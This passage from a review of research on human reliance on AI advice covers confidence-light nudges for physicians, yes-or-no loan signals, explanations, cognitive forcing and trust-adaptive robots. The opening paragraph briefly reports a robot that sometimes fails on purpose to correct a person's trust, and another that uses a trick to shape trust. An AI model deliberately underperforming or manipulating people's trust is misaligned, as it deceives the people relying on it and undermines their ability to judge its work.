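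Another answer is to leave trust out of the reward and restrict what the system can do. Akash and colleagues' reward depends on the participant's choice of armour, so the system is rewarded when someone rejects a wrong recommendation. When the reward gave most weight to decisions, two of their policies showed the thermal images if estimated trust was very high, to guard against over-reliance. The system controls how much true information to show but cannot change the recommendation, so it cannot use the same trick as Guo, Shi and Yang's robot. This restriction would also stop a system from failing on purpose, which Heintzman and Williams note the table-clearing robot would sometimes do to correct an inappropriate level of trust.

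### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Other remedies do not need an operator model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial in Pakistan, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained planted errors.

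One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a "nudge" that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and showed a rating and coloured light for each recommendation. Three language models set the colour by rating their confidence that the recommendation was right. According to the trial's registration entry, which Lahore University of Management Sciences submitted under the same title, green means an average confidence of 100%, red means confidence below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange means anything in between.

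Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped overall, but the figure combines cases with right and wrong advice. It could reflect a gain of 15.2 points on the cases with wrong advice and no change on the others, or a gain of 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and a loss of 4.8 on the others. The second result would mean that the nudge also made physicians too sceptical of correct advice.

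The light is probably the more useful part of the nudge because it shows which recommendations to doubt, while the accuracy figure is the same for every case. But the trial tested them together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The light may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. The recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, and according to the registration, GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated them. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the model was checking mistakes it had not made. It may be less likely to flag its own mistakes, and the other two models may make some of the same ones. If the light turned green for a shared mistake, physicians could become more likely to accept it.

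### Replacing a score with a yes or no

An AI can sometimes help people more by giving them less information. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's *Calibrated Coarsening* (2025), 149 American loan specialists decided whether to approve real past loan applications. The researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the borrower would repay. In the other three they saw only whether this estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

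| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The threshold of 50 beat the full score by 4.0 percentage points, or 2.9 after adjustment for differences between applications. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster. Simplicity alone does not explain the improvement, because the other two thresholds did no better than having no AI.

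Dreyfuss and Hoong's explanation is that showing people only a yes or no, instead of the AI's score, can counteract their tendency to give the AI too little weight. Suppose a specialist's final estimate gives 60% weight to their own estimate and 40% to the AI's score, and they approve any loan above 50. If their own estimate is 40 and the AI's score is 55, their final estimate is 46 and they reject the loan. If they learn only that the score is above 50, they use the average of such scores, say 75, so their final estimate is 54 and they approve it.

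The simpler signal also makes some decisions worse. If the specialist's own estimate is 20 and they see an AI score of 98, they would reach 51 and approve the loan. If they knew only that the score was above 50, they would reach 42 and reject it. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often each situation arises, so the idea needed an experiment.

The improvement came mostly from approving good borrowers whom specialists would otherwise have rejected, so the signal reduced under-reliance. It probably did not reduce over-reliance, because the specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI's score already reflected, and so had no reliable way to recognise its mistakes. The AI alone would have been right in 82% of cases. If the specialists followed it equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy implies that they followed it in about 81% of cases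 with the full score and 87% with the yes or no. Out of 1,000 applications, they would then have accepted about 51 more correct outputs and 11 more wrong ones with the yes or no than with the full score.

That exchange is good when the AI knows everything the operator knows, but it could be bad when the operator has other information, as the radiologists with access to clinical histories did. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. The two results are compatible if Lu's loan officers knew things about applicants that the AI did not.

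People may not choose the signal that suits them best. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let 149 specialists choose, 69 chose the full score, 45 a yes or no, and 35 no AI. Half of those who had done best with a yes or no chose the full score. But each person had made only ten decisions in each condition, so luck would have strongly influenced which condition seemed best.

### Explanations and judging first

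Designers often add explanations, hoping operators will notice when the system's reasoning is poor. This works only if explanations of wrong answers look less convincing than explanations of right ones. Otherwise, explanations make people more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike. In the skin-cancer experiment, for example, explanations increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice.

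Reviews of other experiments describe the same problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can increase reliance without improving joint decisions, and *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites evidence that they can increase reliance on wrong recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, links to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources offer only weak support.

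The form of an explanation can affect both accuracy and reliance. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which step-by-step explanations improved radiologists' accuracy and supported more appropriate reliance. Lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors commonly use such lists. This may be because a doctor can check each step of an argument against the image, while a list offers several plausible answers and little to check.

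Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which includes making operators judge a case before they see the advice. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing reduced over-reliance, although people liked it less than interfaces that let them act quickly. But judging first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. Dreyfuss and Hoong also found no systematic difference between showing specialists the application first and showing them the AI's signal first, or between requiring an estimate in between and not requiring one. Their test was limited because the AI's signal came first in only about a tenth of cases.

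Forcing may reduce over-reliance only because it makes people stick to their first answer and so reject more advice of every kind, as in Ruth's case. To show that forcing works, researchers need to report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. People who are forced to stop may also not check anything. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, 63 people tried a literature-review tool with compulsory checkpoints, and 35% still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked.

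### Has adapting to the individual beaten a good fixed design?

The strongest evidence for adapting to the operator comes from *When To Seek Help* (2024), in which a person supervised a robot, helped when it asked, and intervened if they thought it was about to fail. The researchers used data from one experiment to estimate a POMDP, then tested the resulting policy on people in another. It performed better than the best policy that ignored trust, which is a much stronger baseline than a robot that starts with the glass. The model also suggested, unexpectedly, that asking for help with complex tasks could increase people's trust.

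That result concerns how well a person and a robot complete a task together, and does not show that adapting helps people tell right advice from wrong. There is still no comparable evidence that automated advice works better when it adapts to the individual than when it has a good fixed design.

Dreyfuss and Hoong's data suggest that modelling the operator might improve reliance. Compared with no AI, the threshold of 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points but women's by only 2.6. They fitted a hierarchical model to estimate how each specialist combined their own opinion with the AI's signal. The model predicted that 55% of specialists would do best with the threshold of 50, 30% with 70 and 15% with 30. Giving each specialist their best threshold would raise average accuracy by a predicted 2.5 points over using 50 for everyone.

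This prediction is uncertain because it relies on ten decisions per person in each condition, few enough that chance alone typically moves a person's accuracy by about 14 points. Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate the benefit, although the hierarchical model reduces this problem.

Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment to test the prediction on 200 to 300 loan staff. Half were to get a threshold chosen using their own earlier decisions, a quarter the threshold of 50, and the rest a format that had worked well on average in the first stage. The last two are strong fixed designs, so the experiment would provide the comparison that most studies of adaptive systems lack. It was due to finish in June 2025, but the registry entry, last updated that May, contains no results.
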